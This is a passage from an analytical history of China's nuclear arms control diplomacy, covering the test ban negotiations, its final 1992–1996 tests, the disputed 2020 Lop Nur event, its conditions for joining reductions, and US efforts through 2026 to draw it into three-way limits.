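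India saw the rule as an attempt to coerce it and blocked the treaty in the Conference. Other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China thus won a rule that has kept the treaty from taking effect. The rule did not limit China's own freedom, since China is one of the 44 and can itself keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying.

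### Whether China was playing for time

China kept testing while it negotiated, so its demands may have served to slow the talks until it had finished. ACRONYM wrote in 1996 that China did not want a treaty before that year because it wanted to continue testing. In autumn 1995, many negotiators feared that China was maintaining its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions until President Clinton left office, hoping that a Republican successor would reject the treaty and take the blame.

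The timing fits the milder suspicion. China gave up the exemption and the no-first-use article on 6 June 1996. It carried out a test two days later, then announced that it would stop after one more. Moher quoted Sha as saying on 6 June that Beijing had "made a political decision to participate in earnest". If that decision was recent, China had not been fully earnest before, although Sha may have meant only to reassure his colleagues.

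China also promised to stop testing only when the treaty entered into force, ACRONYM reported in October 1995. States normally comply with a treaty once they sign it. Because the ratification rule would have let India block entry into force, China's wording would have allowed it to test for years after signing. The moratorium China announced in June 1996 removed that possibility. According to Zou, China announced it partly to increase confidence that it would sign on schedule.

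A wish to delay probably does not fully explain China's demands. Beijing had said publicly in 1993 that it wanted a treaty by 1996, and it kept to that date. Although Johnson's book titles its section on 1994 "Starting positions and stalling tactics", other countries also stood to gain from a slow start. All five nuclear powers had resisted an earlier deadline, and France had its own reasons to wait.

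Zou, a member of the delegation, predictably presents China as seeking a fair and verifiable treaty that every country would join. Her account is more useful for its ranking of China's demands. It lists abuse of inspections and the rule on ratification as the two issues on which China was toughest in the later stage of the talks. It does not list peaceful nuclear explosions, over which Sha had fought almost alone for two years.

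The timing of events supports her ranking. If China had made a demand only to gain time for testing, the demand should have lost its value once testing was over. But China was still threatening to withhold its signature over the inspection vote in August, after its last test, so that demand must have served some other purpose. By contrast, China dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful explosions as the test series was ending. The approaching deadline could also explain that concession, since every delegation was under pressure to trade in June. Still, of all China's demands, the exemption is the one most convincingly explained by a wish to delay or to keep a way to test.

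China's firmest demands, for a high bar for inspections and a strict ratification rule, had more to do with military secrecy and with rivals outside the treaty than with being a latecomer. Russia, with about 16 times as many tests, also wanted a high bar for inspections, and both Britain and Russia insisted on the strict ratification rule. China's weaker position shows more clearly in its refusal to allow small tests that only the United States could exploit, and in its objection to evidence that only the richest states could collect. Sha later counted China, with Britain and France, among the "junior" nuclear countries, but Britain could rely on American test facilities and did not object to American satellites.

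### What China held and what it gave up

| Demand | Result | When settled | Who else wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exemption for very small weapon tests | Held | August to October 1995 | The non-nuclear states |
| Ratification by every state able to test | Held | 28 June 1996 | Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt |
| A high vote to approve inspections | Mostly held, at 30 of 51 | Early August 1996 | Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel |
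| No inspections based on national technical means | Given up, except for reports from spies | June to August 1996 | Pakistan and, in part, other non-aligned states |
| International satellites and pulse sensors | Given up, for a promise to study them | June 1996 | Pakistan |
| Permission for peaceful nuclear explosions | Given up, for a right to raise the matter later | June 1996 | Iran, in a much stricter form |
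| No first use and security assurances in the text | Given up | June 1996 | No other nuclear power |

China did best when at least one other nuclear power, or nearly all the non-nuclear states, wanted the same thing. It had little or no such support on peaceful explosions, satellites and no first use, and it settled for a promise of later discussion or for nothing. It never carried out a threat to block the treaty over any of these issues. The one threat that changed the final text concerned four votes on the Executive Council, and Britain, France and Russia had already been willing to accommodate China on that point.

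## 1992–2026: the last tests, the signature and the dispute over compliance

China conducted nine underground nuclear tests at Lop Nur between May 1992 and July 1996, as many as in the eleven years from 1981 to 1991. Six of the nine took place while its diplomats were negotiating the test ban in Geneva.

The table gives two sets of yields. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia 1997), a study for the US Congress, reproduces estimates that the CIA compiled from open sources, mainly press reports. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, by Reed (2008), a former weapons designer, relies on what Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman, an intelligence chief at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

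| Date | CIA estimate (kilotons) | Yield in Reed (kilotons) | Purpose according to Reed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May 1992 | 700–1,800 | 420 | Partial-yield test related to the last atmospheric test, in 1980 |
| 25 September 1992 | 15 | 10 | Partial-yield test of an earlier device, with a more sophisticated first stage |
| 5 October 1993 | 20–40 | 40–50 | Follow-up to the previous test, with the first use of insensitive high explosive |
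| 10 June 1994 | 10–40 | 50 | Safety and reliability |
| 7 October 1994 | 40–150 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | 140 | Safety and reliability |
| 17 August 1995 | 20–80 | 90 | Safety and reliability |
| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | 5 and 90 | Two devices fired together, both probably with insensitive high explosive |
| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | 10 | Possibly a final safety test |

Insensitive high explosive is hard to set off by accident. Reed counts the two devices of June 1996 separately, so his list has 46 tests instead of the usual 45. The two sources disagree most about the yield of the first test. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) cites a third estimate, about 660 kilotons. All three figures are far above the 150-kiloton limit the United States and the Soviet Union had set for their own underground tests, though that limit did not bind China.

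### What the tests were for

China has published little about the purpose of these tests, so most accounts rest on inference. Medalia inferred that the series was meant to produce small, light warheads for new missiles. One clue was that, leaving out the largest explosions, most Chinese tests from 1972 to 1992 had yields of 10 kilotons or less, while those from 1993 to 1996 were mostly well above 20. Another was that China fired seven of its last nine tests in vertical shafts. American engineers mainly used such shafts to develop weapons, and long tunnels to expose military equipment to radiation.

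China was also developing missiles that needed lighter warheads. The road-mobile DF-31 was to carry 700 kilograms about 8,000 kilometres, and the JL-2 was a related submarine-launched missile. Medalia had no figures for how weight affected the range of Chinese missiles, but each extra kilogram shortens the range of the American Trident II by about two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres). At that rate, a warhead 100 kilograms lighter would add about 370 kilometres. A lighter warhead also leaves room for decoys against missile defences, or for a second warhead. Medalia wrote that without the final series of tests, most of these advances "might well have been foreclosed".

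Reed's Chinese sources said instead that China had finished developing its stockpile with the test of 25 September 1992, and that the later tests dealt with engineering, safety and reliability. China did have a safety problem. In 1990 its scientists admitted to Stillman that one of their weapons could produce some nuclear yield if it detonated accidentally.

The two accounts are compatible, because one explosion could both serve as a safety test and prove a new warhead. Insensitive explosive delivers less energy for its weight, so a designer who adopts it has to rework the first stage of the bomb and may want to test the result. Chinese scientists also had a reason to stress safety, because it was easier to defend abroad than new weapons. NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists a Chinese warhead miniaturisation programme that ran from 1990 to 1996, the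 year of the last test. On this evidence, smaller warheads were probably the main purpose of the series, and safety was part of the same work.

Some of the design knowledge may have come from abroad. According to the Wisconsin Project, a committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that in the 1980s China stole information about the W-88, a compact American warhead. American analysts believed that China tested a warhead with similar characteristics in the mid-1990s, though it had not put one into service.

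China may also have wanted data from the tests for computer models. In October 1994 a senior Foreign Ministry official told the Los Angeles Times (1994) and other Western reporters that China planned "a few more" tests and was interested in an American proposal to replace tests with computer simulation. In 1990, according to Reed, China had only one supercomputer able to run the two-dimensional calculations its designers needed. It was in Changsha, and designers from Beijing had to travel there until they got their own in 1993. During the September 1992 test, scientists used an instrument that took images inside the bomb's first stage as it burned. Such measurements are useful for checking a computer model, but neither Reed nor Medalia says that China conducted any of the tests for that reason.

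The official also gave a political motive. He said China needed a little more testing "just to show that we can do it", so that nobody would try to blackmail it.

As early as 1986, Chinese warhead designers warned the leadership that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree on a test ban, and the Party's Central Committee approved a plan to test faster and finish their designs. In 1995 Bellamy, the defence correspondent of The Independent, reported that China, like France, was using its last opportunity to test before the ban.

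### The moratorium and the signature

The Chinese government promised, in a letter to the UN secretary-general after the October 1993 test, to stop testing once a comprehensive ban is "concluded and comes into effect". *Toward a nuclear-weapon-free world*, an essay presenting a Chinese perspective, quotes the letter.

China stopped testing without waiting for the treaty to take effect. After its test of 8 June 1996, it announced that it would conduct only one more. It conducted that test on 29 July and declared a moratorium starting the next day. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature and eight weeks after the last test.

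In its statement of 29 July, the Chinese government called the moratorium a response to the appeals of non-nuclear states. It also said that China had "established a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force", which suggests that it believed it could safely stop testing. It set no conditions or end date, but it asked other countries to take several steps, including an agreement not to develop or deploy missile defences that would undermine strategic stability. China had little power to enforce that request, but its lighter warheads left room for decoys, which could help its missiles get past defences if other countries refused.

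By signing, China gave up the chance to narrow the gap in test experience. It could no longer explode a new design to see whether it worked, and the United States had better computers and laboratory equipment to use in place of tests. Medalia was unsure whether China's last test series had produced warheads light enough to put several on one missile. He thought that if they were slightly too heavy, Chinese engineers might compensate with better fuel or lighter missile parts.

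By the time it signed the test ban treaty, China had data from nine more nuclear explosions and probably had the warhead designs for its next generation of missiles. Its negotiators had also won a high voting threshold for approving inspections and a strict rule on ratification.

China signed the ban even though it preserved a very large gap, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that latecomers refuse every such limit. The signature fits better with a latecomer that wants enough tests for the force it plans, not as many as the leader. Outside pressure may also have mattered. For most of 1992 to 1996 no other country was testing, and China was widely criticized for its tests. China completed the series despite this pressure, so the pressure probably affected its willingness to sign more than its testing schedule.

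### Why China has not ratified

Thirty years later China still has not ratified the treaty. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator in Geneva, blamed the United States in a newspaper article, *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014). He pointed out that Washington had pressed other countries to stop testing, but that the US Senate then refused to approve the treaty and President George W. Bush declined to seek ratification. Sha thought this was why China's legislature hesitated, and said China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified.

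Sha was giving his personal view, and nobody can test his prediction unless the United States ratifies. His explanation is plausible, because the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States. Until then, China would give up a bargaining chip by ratifying and gain no inspections of American sites. But ratifying first would also carry little risk for China, since it would not open Chinese sites to inspection either. Britain and France ratified without waiting for the United States, although as American allies they had less to fear from it.

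Sha also argued that the United States really intended to preserve the overwhelming superiority of its arsenal. This is the old complaint about a freeze, but it is hard to reconcile with the Senate's refusal, because a treaty that locked in an American advantage would have given the Senate a good reason to approve it. Sha's argument works only if Washington wanted other countries to stop testing while keeping its own option to resume.

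One advantage for China of signing without ratifying is that it gets credit for having stopped testing, yet nobody can demand an inspection at Lop Nur. The United States is in the same position with its test site in Nevada. All five recognised nuclear powers have held back from open testing.

### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

On the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, praised its "combination of restraint, reliability, and responsibility". By then the United States had accused China of breaking the moratorium.

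In August 2019 the State Department said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", without concluding that it had violated the test ban. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), Thomas DiNanno, a US under-secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and that it had tried to hide its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

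Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research centre in Washington, that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

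The 2020 event was tiny compared with known tests. Those at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a tsunami work group in California. Because magnitude is logarithmic, even the weakest of them shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event. Estimates of the 2020 yield also differ. American officials now put it at 10 tons, while Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, gives about five.

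### What the monitors could and could not confirm

Robert Floyd heads the organisation in Vienna that runs the treaty's monitoring system. On 6 February he said that its stations had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute. On 17 February Floyd (2026) reported that the system had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" on that date. The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart, although estimated locations for such weak signals can be very inaccurate.

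The two statements do not contradict each other. The system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far smaller. Floyd said the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence, so he neither cleared China nor supported the American charge. His finding of two events complicates Yeaw's claim of a single explosion, but one could have been an explosion and the other something else.

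NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. Its compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. An explosion tends to produce this pattern because it pushes outwards in all directions. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

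Satellite pictures have not settled the matter either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by CSIS, another Washington research centre, compared images of the tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the event. CSIS called what happened on the day of the event "difficult to verify". It considered the area suited to decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but China conducted its known underground tests in granite and other rock, where decoupling is less effective. Liang cites the National Research Council's 2012 assessment, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70, but that in rock the factor would be only 20 to 40.

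The real yield affects how much China could have learned. If the seismic signal looked like a 10-ton explosion and a rock cavity had muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield was between 200 and 400 tons. Explosions of that size can help designers improve implosion weapons and confirm that compact ones work. Designers would have learned less from a test of only 10 tons.

During the Geneva talks, China reportedly preferred a yield limit of several hundred tons if the treaty had to allow small tests. DiNanno says China is now preparing for tests in the same range. China had a plausible motive to test, since it has far less test data than the United States, but that doesn't show that the explosion took place. Weitz suggests that Washington may have further intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants. If so, other governments cannot check it, a problem China raised in the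 1990s when it objected to inspections based on American data.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, and urged all five recognised nuclear powers to renew their commitment to a moratorium. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he discussed China, so Lin's suspicion about the timing is reasonable. But a self-serving motive would not make the accusation false, and American suspicions about Lop Nur were already public in 2019.

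An on-site inspection in 2020, while traces were fresh, might have answered the question, but the treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, made this point in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) and called the available data inconclusive. China had helped create this obstacle to inspection by insisting on a strict ratification rule.

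### The talks of 2026

The two governments also talked privately during their public dispute. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that the administration had been discussing the 2020 event and China's growing arsenal with Beijing, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers also met in New York in the week of 5 October. In May the United States, Britain and France had proposed that the five discuss confidence-building measures for test monitoring, including better ways to detect very small explosions.

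Accounts conflict on who first suggested that American and Chinese experts visit each other's nuclear sites. On 6 October CNN reported, citing one source, that Chinese officials had raised the idea earlier in the year. The source said that the two sides had discussed visits to nuclear laboratories and that Washington was open to discussing test sites as well. CNN described the discussions as informal and preliminary. Three days later senior Chinese officials told *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, that China had not proposed reciprocal visits.

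Both versions come from unnamed sources. They may describe the same conversation, because one side could have taken an informal remark as an offer that the other never meant to make. The Chinese officials denied making the proposal, which leaves open whether the subject came up. Washington could use its version to present its pressure as working, while Beijing could use its own to avoid looking as if it had something to answer for. Former American officials told CNN that China might have floated the idea to create a good mood before a summit.

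Such visits have a precedent. In 1990, before China joined the NPT, it invited Stillman to tour its weapons laboratories and then Lop Nur. He saw rigs drilling shafts for future tests, and his hosts told him about past ones. Reed thinks they mainly wanted scientific respect, and perhaps also to deter the United States by showing what they could do. But China chose what Stillman saw, and visitors trying to rule out secret tests would need some say in where they went and what they measured.

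The United States is also working on detection without Chinese help. On 30 September it set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). CNN put the explosion at 16 tons and described it as the second in a series of experiments designed to mimic the alleged Chinese test. The results could make a future accusation easier to check, but they would be less useful for the 2020 event because few recordings of it exist.

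On 8 October, the day before the Chinese denial, Yeaw repeated the allegation at a US event at the United Nations. Several diplomats called his presentation "confrontational". The US mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Beijing may find it harder to open Lop Nur to a government that has already announced its conclusion. A US official told CNN that Trump and Xi had not discussed site visits when they met in September. Their Shenzhen summit with Putin in November produced no concrete agreement on arms control, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On*.

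## 1982–2018: the demand that the two largest arsenals cut first

China gave up testing in 1996, but it has never accepted a limit on how many warheads it may have. Its usual reason is that the two largest nuclear powers must cut first, a demand it made at the UN in 1978 and repeated in 2026 in the People's Daily's *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?*

Foreign Minister Huang Hua turned the demand into a specific condition on 11 June 1982, at the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union should "stop testing, improving or manufacturing nuclear weapons" and cut all types of their nuclear weapons and delivery systems by half (United Nations, 1982). If they did so first, he said, China was ready to join all the other nuclear states in ending development and production, and in reducing and eventually destroying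 their weapons.

Huang proposed that the other nuclear states, including China, reduce "according to an agreed scale and procedure", which they still had to negotiate. He did not promise that China would also cut by half. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* describes China as willing "to do the same" as the superpowers, which makes the offer sound more generous than it was. China's promise also depended on all the other nuclear states taking part, so a British or French refusal could have given it a reason to wait. Huang also wanted cuts in conventional forces at the same time.

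Even so, the offer would have required China to stop building warheads once the superpowers had made their cuts. One speaker at the session put the world's total at some 40,000 warheads, while another put the two superpowers' total alone at around 50,000. The figures conflict, but halving either would have left 20,000 to 25,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. China's arsenal was far smaller, so it was formally offering to accept a freeze at a much lower level.

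In the same speech, Huang said that the party with the upper hand in an arms race "would seek to freeze the status quo", while the other party would try to catch up. He was talking about the two superpowers, but the remark applied to China as well.

American intelligence analysts doubted that China wanted to take part. In the CIA's *China at the UN* (1982), a memorandum dated three days before the speech, they argued that staying out of arms talks let Beijing criticise the superpowers' arsenals while it developed its own. They also thought that China feared a US–Soviet agreement that would increase the Soviet threat to it. The analysts had not predicted the 50 per cent offer, but setting a condition that the superpowers seemed unlikely to meet would have served China as well as staying out. The two governments were about to open their Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), and eight years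 later, according to *START and China's Policy on Nuclear Weapons and Disarmament in the 1990s*, they were still only close to a treaty.

### How the condition changed

China soon began to state its condition without a number. *Committee debate towards fewer weapons hope*, a report on a Soviet-era UN debate, says China asked the two powers to "drastically reduce" their stockpiles. China's State Council Information Office used similar wording to describe the 1982 proposal in its 1995 white paper, omitting the 50 per cent figure. Huang had also used vaguer wording elsewhere in his speech, where he spoke of "substantial" cuts.

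The table lists China's main demands alongside the American and Soviet or Russian arsenals. The figures measure different things, so only the first and last rows allow a rough comparison of totals.

| Year | What China asked for | What the two powers had or had agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons; cut all types by half | About 40,000 to 50,000 warheads together, including more than 15,000 strategic ones |
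| 1994 | Carry out existing treaties on schedule; make further substantial cuts | An agreed limit of 3,000 to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads each, under a treaty that never took effect |
| 2012 | Make further "drastic" cuts; abandon missile defences that disrupt the strategic balance | A limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, to take effect by 2018 |
| 2020 | The United States should come down to China's level | 5,800 American and 6,375 Russian warheads, against 320 Chinese ones |

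The 1994 limit comes from START II, which *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000) describes. In 1997 Washington and Moscow set a target of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each for a third treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between United States of America and Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, but they never concluded it. The Moscow Times reported the 2012 demands in *China Wants 'Drastic' Russia, U.S. Arms Cuts*. The 2020 totals are SIPRI estimates, cited in The Defense Post's *China Says Would Join Nuclear Talks if US Reduces Arsenal* (2020).

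The two powers probably met the 50 per cent condition during the 1990s, and by 2020 their combined total of 12,175 warheads was about 70 to 75 per cent below the 1982 figures. Much of the reduction came from shorter-range tactical weapons, which the START treaties did not cover. The Soviet Union had about 22,000 of these in 1991, and Russia probably had fewer than 4,000 by 2000, according to Brookings' *Nuclear Arms Control at a Crossroads* (2000).

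The United States and Russia had also stopped testing before China did, but they kept improving their missiles, submarines and bombers. A Russian specialist whom Brookings cites believed that Russia was still making new warheads around 2000, though very slowly. China could therefore say truthfully that the two powers had not met all its 1982 conditions.

### Whether China moved the goalposts

China dropped the number from its condition and then added new demands. In June 2005, for example, Hu Xiaodi, China's disarmament ambassador, told the Conference on Disarmament that nuclear disarmament required limits on missile defence and no weapons in space, according to Space War's *China Urges To Advance Int'l Nuclear Disarmament Process* (2005). Huang had not made either demand a condition for China to join reductions.

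The timing weakens the charge a little. China was already using the vaguer wording before the Soviet Union broke up, which was before the largest cuts. It did not drop the number in response to the two powers reaching it, though it may have wanted to avoid a commitment that they might one day be able to hold it to.

China replies that the remaining gap was still enormous. In 2020 the United States had about 18 warheads for each Chinese one, and Russia had about 20. But this does not answer the charge of inconsistency, because in 1982 China had offered to join reductions at a point when the two powers would still have had 20,000 or more warheads between them. By 2020 they had about 12,000, and China was asking for much deeper cuts before it would join.

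China has a better argument when it points to missile defence. Chinese warheads that survive a first strike must still get past the enemy's defences, so if the United States halves its arsenal but builds good defences, China may be no safer than before. This is why China added a condition as American plans for missile defence advanced. But if defences also count, no particular number of American warheads is low enough, and China did not name one during these years.

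China also softened its position on testing. In 1982 it offered to stop testing only after the superpowers had stopped and halved their arsenals. In its 1994 proposals to the UN, it called for a test ban by 1996 without first asking for a cut of any particular size. It was more willing to give up further tests than to discuss the size of its arsenal. This may be because China had started testing late and had nearly finished, because its government dislikes having others count its weapons, or both.

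### The fissile material cut-off and weapons in space

China has also avoided committing itself on the material for warheads. A fissile material cut-off treaty would end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, though it would not by itself reduce existing stocks. China reportedly stopped making both by about 1990 but, unlike the other four recognised nuclear powers, has never declared a moratorium. The treaty would therefore not have interrupted any current Chinese production, but it would have removed the option to restart.

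At first China supported a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. It included a cut-off in its 1994 package, and in the 1995 white paper China's State Council Information Office wrote that a Chinese delegation was already taking part in the negotiations, although these had not yet begun. *FMCT and PAROS* (Zhang 2002) reports that members of the Conference on Disarmament argued for years over what to discuss and whether to link the treaty to nuclear disarmament. They agreed to convene a negotiating committee only in August 1998, and the talks soon ended because members could not agree to renew the committee's mandate.

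On 11 March 1999 China proposed a separate committee to negotiate a ban on testing, deploying or using any weapons in space. The Conference on Disarmament's *Reestablishment of an ad hoc committee* (1999) contains the draft mandate. The Acronym Institute commented that China had "raised the stakes". Because the Conference works by consensus, China could delay talks on the fissile material cut-off until it got talks on space, and the United States could refuse the space talks.

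Washington wanted to negotiate a cut-off treaty but was willing only to discuss space weapons and nuclear disarmament. It maintained that there was no arms race in space and that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans stationing weapons of mass destruction there, was enough. Hu answered that China wanted "negotiating mechanisms" for all three subjects, the Arms Control Association reported in 2000. That year the members of the NPT, including China, urged the Conference to finish a cut-off treaty within five years. But Hu later argued that preventing an arms race in space was at least as important as the cut-off, according to the Arms Control Association's *CD Ends First Part of Session in Deadlock*.

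In a statement reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, China said that the United States was speeding up work on missile defence and space weapons, and that the American and Russian arsenals could still destroy the world many times over. It therefore wanted the Conference to give nuclear disarmament and space higher priority than the cut-off.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China submitted its first working paper on space weapons in 1985, so it did not invent the issue to block the cut-off. But in August 1998 it let the cut-off committee go ahead without a parallel committee to negotiate on space. Zhang attributes the later deadlock to American plans for missile defence and space weapons, which would explain why China then linked the two issues. The delay also suited China because it might want more plutonium later.

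China shared responsibility for the deadlock with other countries. Boese noted in *CD Deadlock Continues as U.S. and China Square Off* that the United States was the only country blocking negotiations on space. The Acronym Institute blamed members' habit of linking issues and the protection of "nuclear privileges", and thought that no government was pushing for a cut-off hard enough to overcome these obstacles. China relaxed its demand around 2003, but the Conference has still not produced a treaty.

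### Why a production freeze worries a state with a small stock

The maximum number of warheads a state can build is its stock of plutonium or enriched uranium divided by the amount in each warhead. The table compares two imaginary states that use only plutonium and have agreed to stop producing it. It assumes that an enemy's first strike would destroy 90 per cent of either state's warheads, and that missile defences would then stop half of the rest.

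| | State with a small stock | State with a large stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium for weapons | 3,000 kg | 40,000 kg |
| Plutonium per warhead | 5 kg | 5 kg |
| Maximum number of warheads | 600 | 8,000 |
| Warheads that survive a first strike | 60 | 800 |
| Warheads that get past missile defences | 30 | 400 |

Before its enemy built missile defences, the smaller state could expect 60 warheads to reach their targets. To get 60 through the new defences, it would need 1,200 warheads and 6,000 kilograms of plutonium, twice what it has. The cut-off would prevent it from making the rest. The larger state would lose the same proportion of its warheads but could still retaliate with 400. It could also make new warheads with plutonium from retired ones.

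This helps explain why China linked the cut-off to missile defence and space weapons. A government that does not know how good its enemy's defences will become cannot be sure how much plutonium it will need. If it accepts a cut-off first, it risks having too little.

A test ban makes the problem worse. If the smaller state's designers could reduce the plutonium in each warhead from five kilograms to four, the same stock would supply 750 warheads instead of 600. But they might need to test the new design before trusting it. A state that has given up both testing and production has fewer ways to respond to better defences.

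A state that stopped producing plutonium could still strengthen its deterrent. If it had 600 warheads and put more of its missiles on trucks or submarines, so that a first strike destroyed only 80 per cent of the warheads, 120 would survive and 60 would get through defences. Decoys could also help. A cut-off is a looser limit than a freeze on warheads, because a state with enough plutonium for 600 warheads that had built only 300 could still double its arsenal. It would need new plutonium only to go beyond 600, so any sign of renewed Chinese production would matter.

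## 2018–2026: American proposals for three-way limits and China's answers

In 2018 the United States began to press for nuclear limits that would bind China as well as Russia. China repeated its older demand that the United States and Russia shrink their larger arsenals first, and the three countries have still not begun negotiating limits. In 2026 Chinese diplomats attacked the idea of three-way arms control talks, but that November Xi Jinping agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

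### The missile treaty and the empty seats in Vienna

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The 1987 treaty barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Trump's main complaint was that Russia had broken the treaty, but he also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The withdrawal took effect in August 2019.

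Joining that treaty would have required China to give up much of its land-based missile force, while the United States could still strike the same targets from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. China was ahead in this category, so the limit would not have kept it behind. China still objected when the United States withdrew. At the 2026 NPT conference, its delegation listed the withdrawal among the American actions it said had undermined arms control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The treaty had suited China because it restricted the other two powers but not China.

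The Trump administration then tried to use New START to bring China into talks on a successor treaty. New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless Washington and Moscow extended it. China declined an invitation to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna on 22 June 2020. At the meeting, the American side put Chinese flags in front of empty seats and published a photograph.

In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen. By SIPRI's estimates for that year, the United States would have had to give up about 5,480 of its 5,800 warheads to match China.

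China risked nothing by making Fu's offer, because he expected Washington to refuse it. But the offer shows that China was prepared to defend equal limits at a low level in public. It has since become less extreme, mostly because China's arsenal has grown. To match China's 620 warheads in January 2026, the United States would have had to give up 88 per cent of its total, including retired weapons, compared with 94 per cent when Fu made the offer.

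Washington and Moscow extended New START for five years in February 2021, shortly after Trump left office, without China.

### The meeting of November 2023

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on nuclear arms control under President Biden, in November 2023. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Americans pushed for more openness about China's forces and for ways to reduce strategic risks, with little success. China did not follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China suspended the talks in 2024.

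China's wish to catch up does not explain well why it stopped the talks, because nobody at the meeting was asking it to give up warheads. Taiwan may have been the real reason. China may also have calculated that the United States wanted the talks more than China did, so it could protest by stopping them and lose little. Or it may have disliked the American agenda. A state with a small arsenal depends partly on its enemy not knowing where the weapons are, so openness is riskier for it than for a state with thousands of them.

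That last argument does not apply to notices of missile launches, which reveal little about where a country keeps its warheads. China has agreed to exchange such notices with Russia but not with the United States. It trails Russia in warheads by at least as much as it trails the United States, so the gap cannot explain the difference. Its closer political relations with Moscow are a better explanation. China also voluntarily notified Washington before two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, but it has rejected calls to commit to doing so. It seems willing to give the United States notice but not to be bound to do so.

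### The end of New START

Trump renewed his proposal in February 2025, soon after returning to office. He said he wanted to talk to Xi and Putin about slowing, stopping and reducing nuclear weapons, and that he would ask them to join him in halving military budgets. Crónica Web's *China dice que Estados Unidos debería liderar el impulso propuesto por Trump* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that the United States and Russia had a special responsibility to disarm first, and that the country with the largest military budget should set an example in cutting it. Halving every budget would have left the United States outspending China by the same ratio.

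New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited deployed warheads and launchers and provided for regular inspections and exchanges of information, but Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. The Trump administration justified letting the treaty lapse by saying it was obsolete without China, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China, according to the Associated Press' *China and Russia say they and U.S. agree on UN reforms* (2026).

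Letting New START expire was a poor trade for Washington unless China could be persuaded to accept limits. The United States lost the legal limits on Russia's arsenal while seeking limits on China's, which is about a seventh of the size. It was also asking China to accept a ceiling just after letting the one on American forces expire. The loss was smaller than it looks, however, because Russia's suspension had already made the treaty less valuable.

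### Three ways to share out the limits

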